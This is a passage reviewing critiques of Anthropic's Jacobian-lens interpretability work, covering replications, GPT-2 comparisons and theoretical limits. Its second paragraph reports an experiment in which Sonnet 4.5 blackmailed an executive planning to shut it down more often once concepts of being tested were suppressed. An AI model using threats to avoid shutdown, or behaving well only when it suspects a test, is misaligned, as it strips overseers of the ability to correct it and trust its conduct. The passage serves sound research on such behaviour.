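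In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the lens a useful but noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and report others wrongly. He finds the swaps of intermediate concepts convincing. But when his team partly replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some prompts, so the argument from layer order may not hold for every model and question.

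Nanda is more doubtful about experiments in which the model writes a long answer. In one, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had held back because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the intervention also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and the absence of that sentence could itself change what the model writes next. Comparing runs with identical visible text up to the decision would help separate the two explanations.

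The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may not extend to small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't refute the swap results in Claude, because the GPT-2 models are much weaker and may have fewer of the hidden reasoning steps that the J-lens is meant to reveal. But analysts should compare the two lenses on the model they want to explain.

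Averaging over many passages also limits what the lens can find. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it even though it changes the logit in every context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours coherent features, roughly those whose influence grows through the layers in a consistent direction. They take no position on whether these features form a "global workspace", a term from the theory of conscious access that Anthropic compares them to. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) find that the readout mainly predicts a few concepts in a short stretch of upcoming text, and report that a modified lens identifies the correct intermediate concepts much more often.
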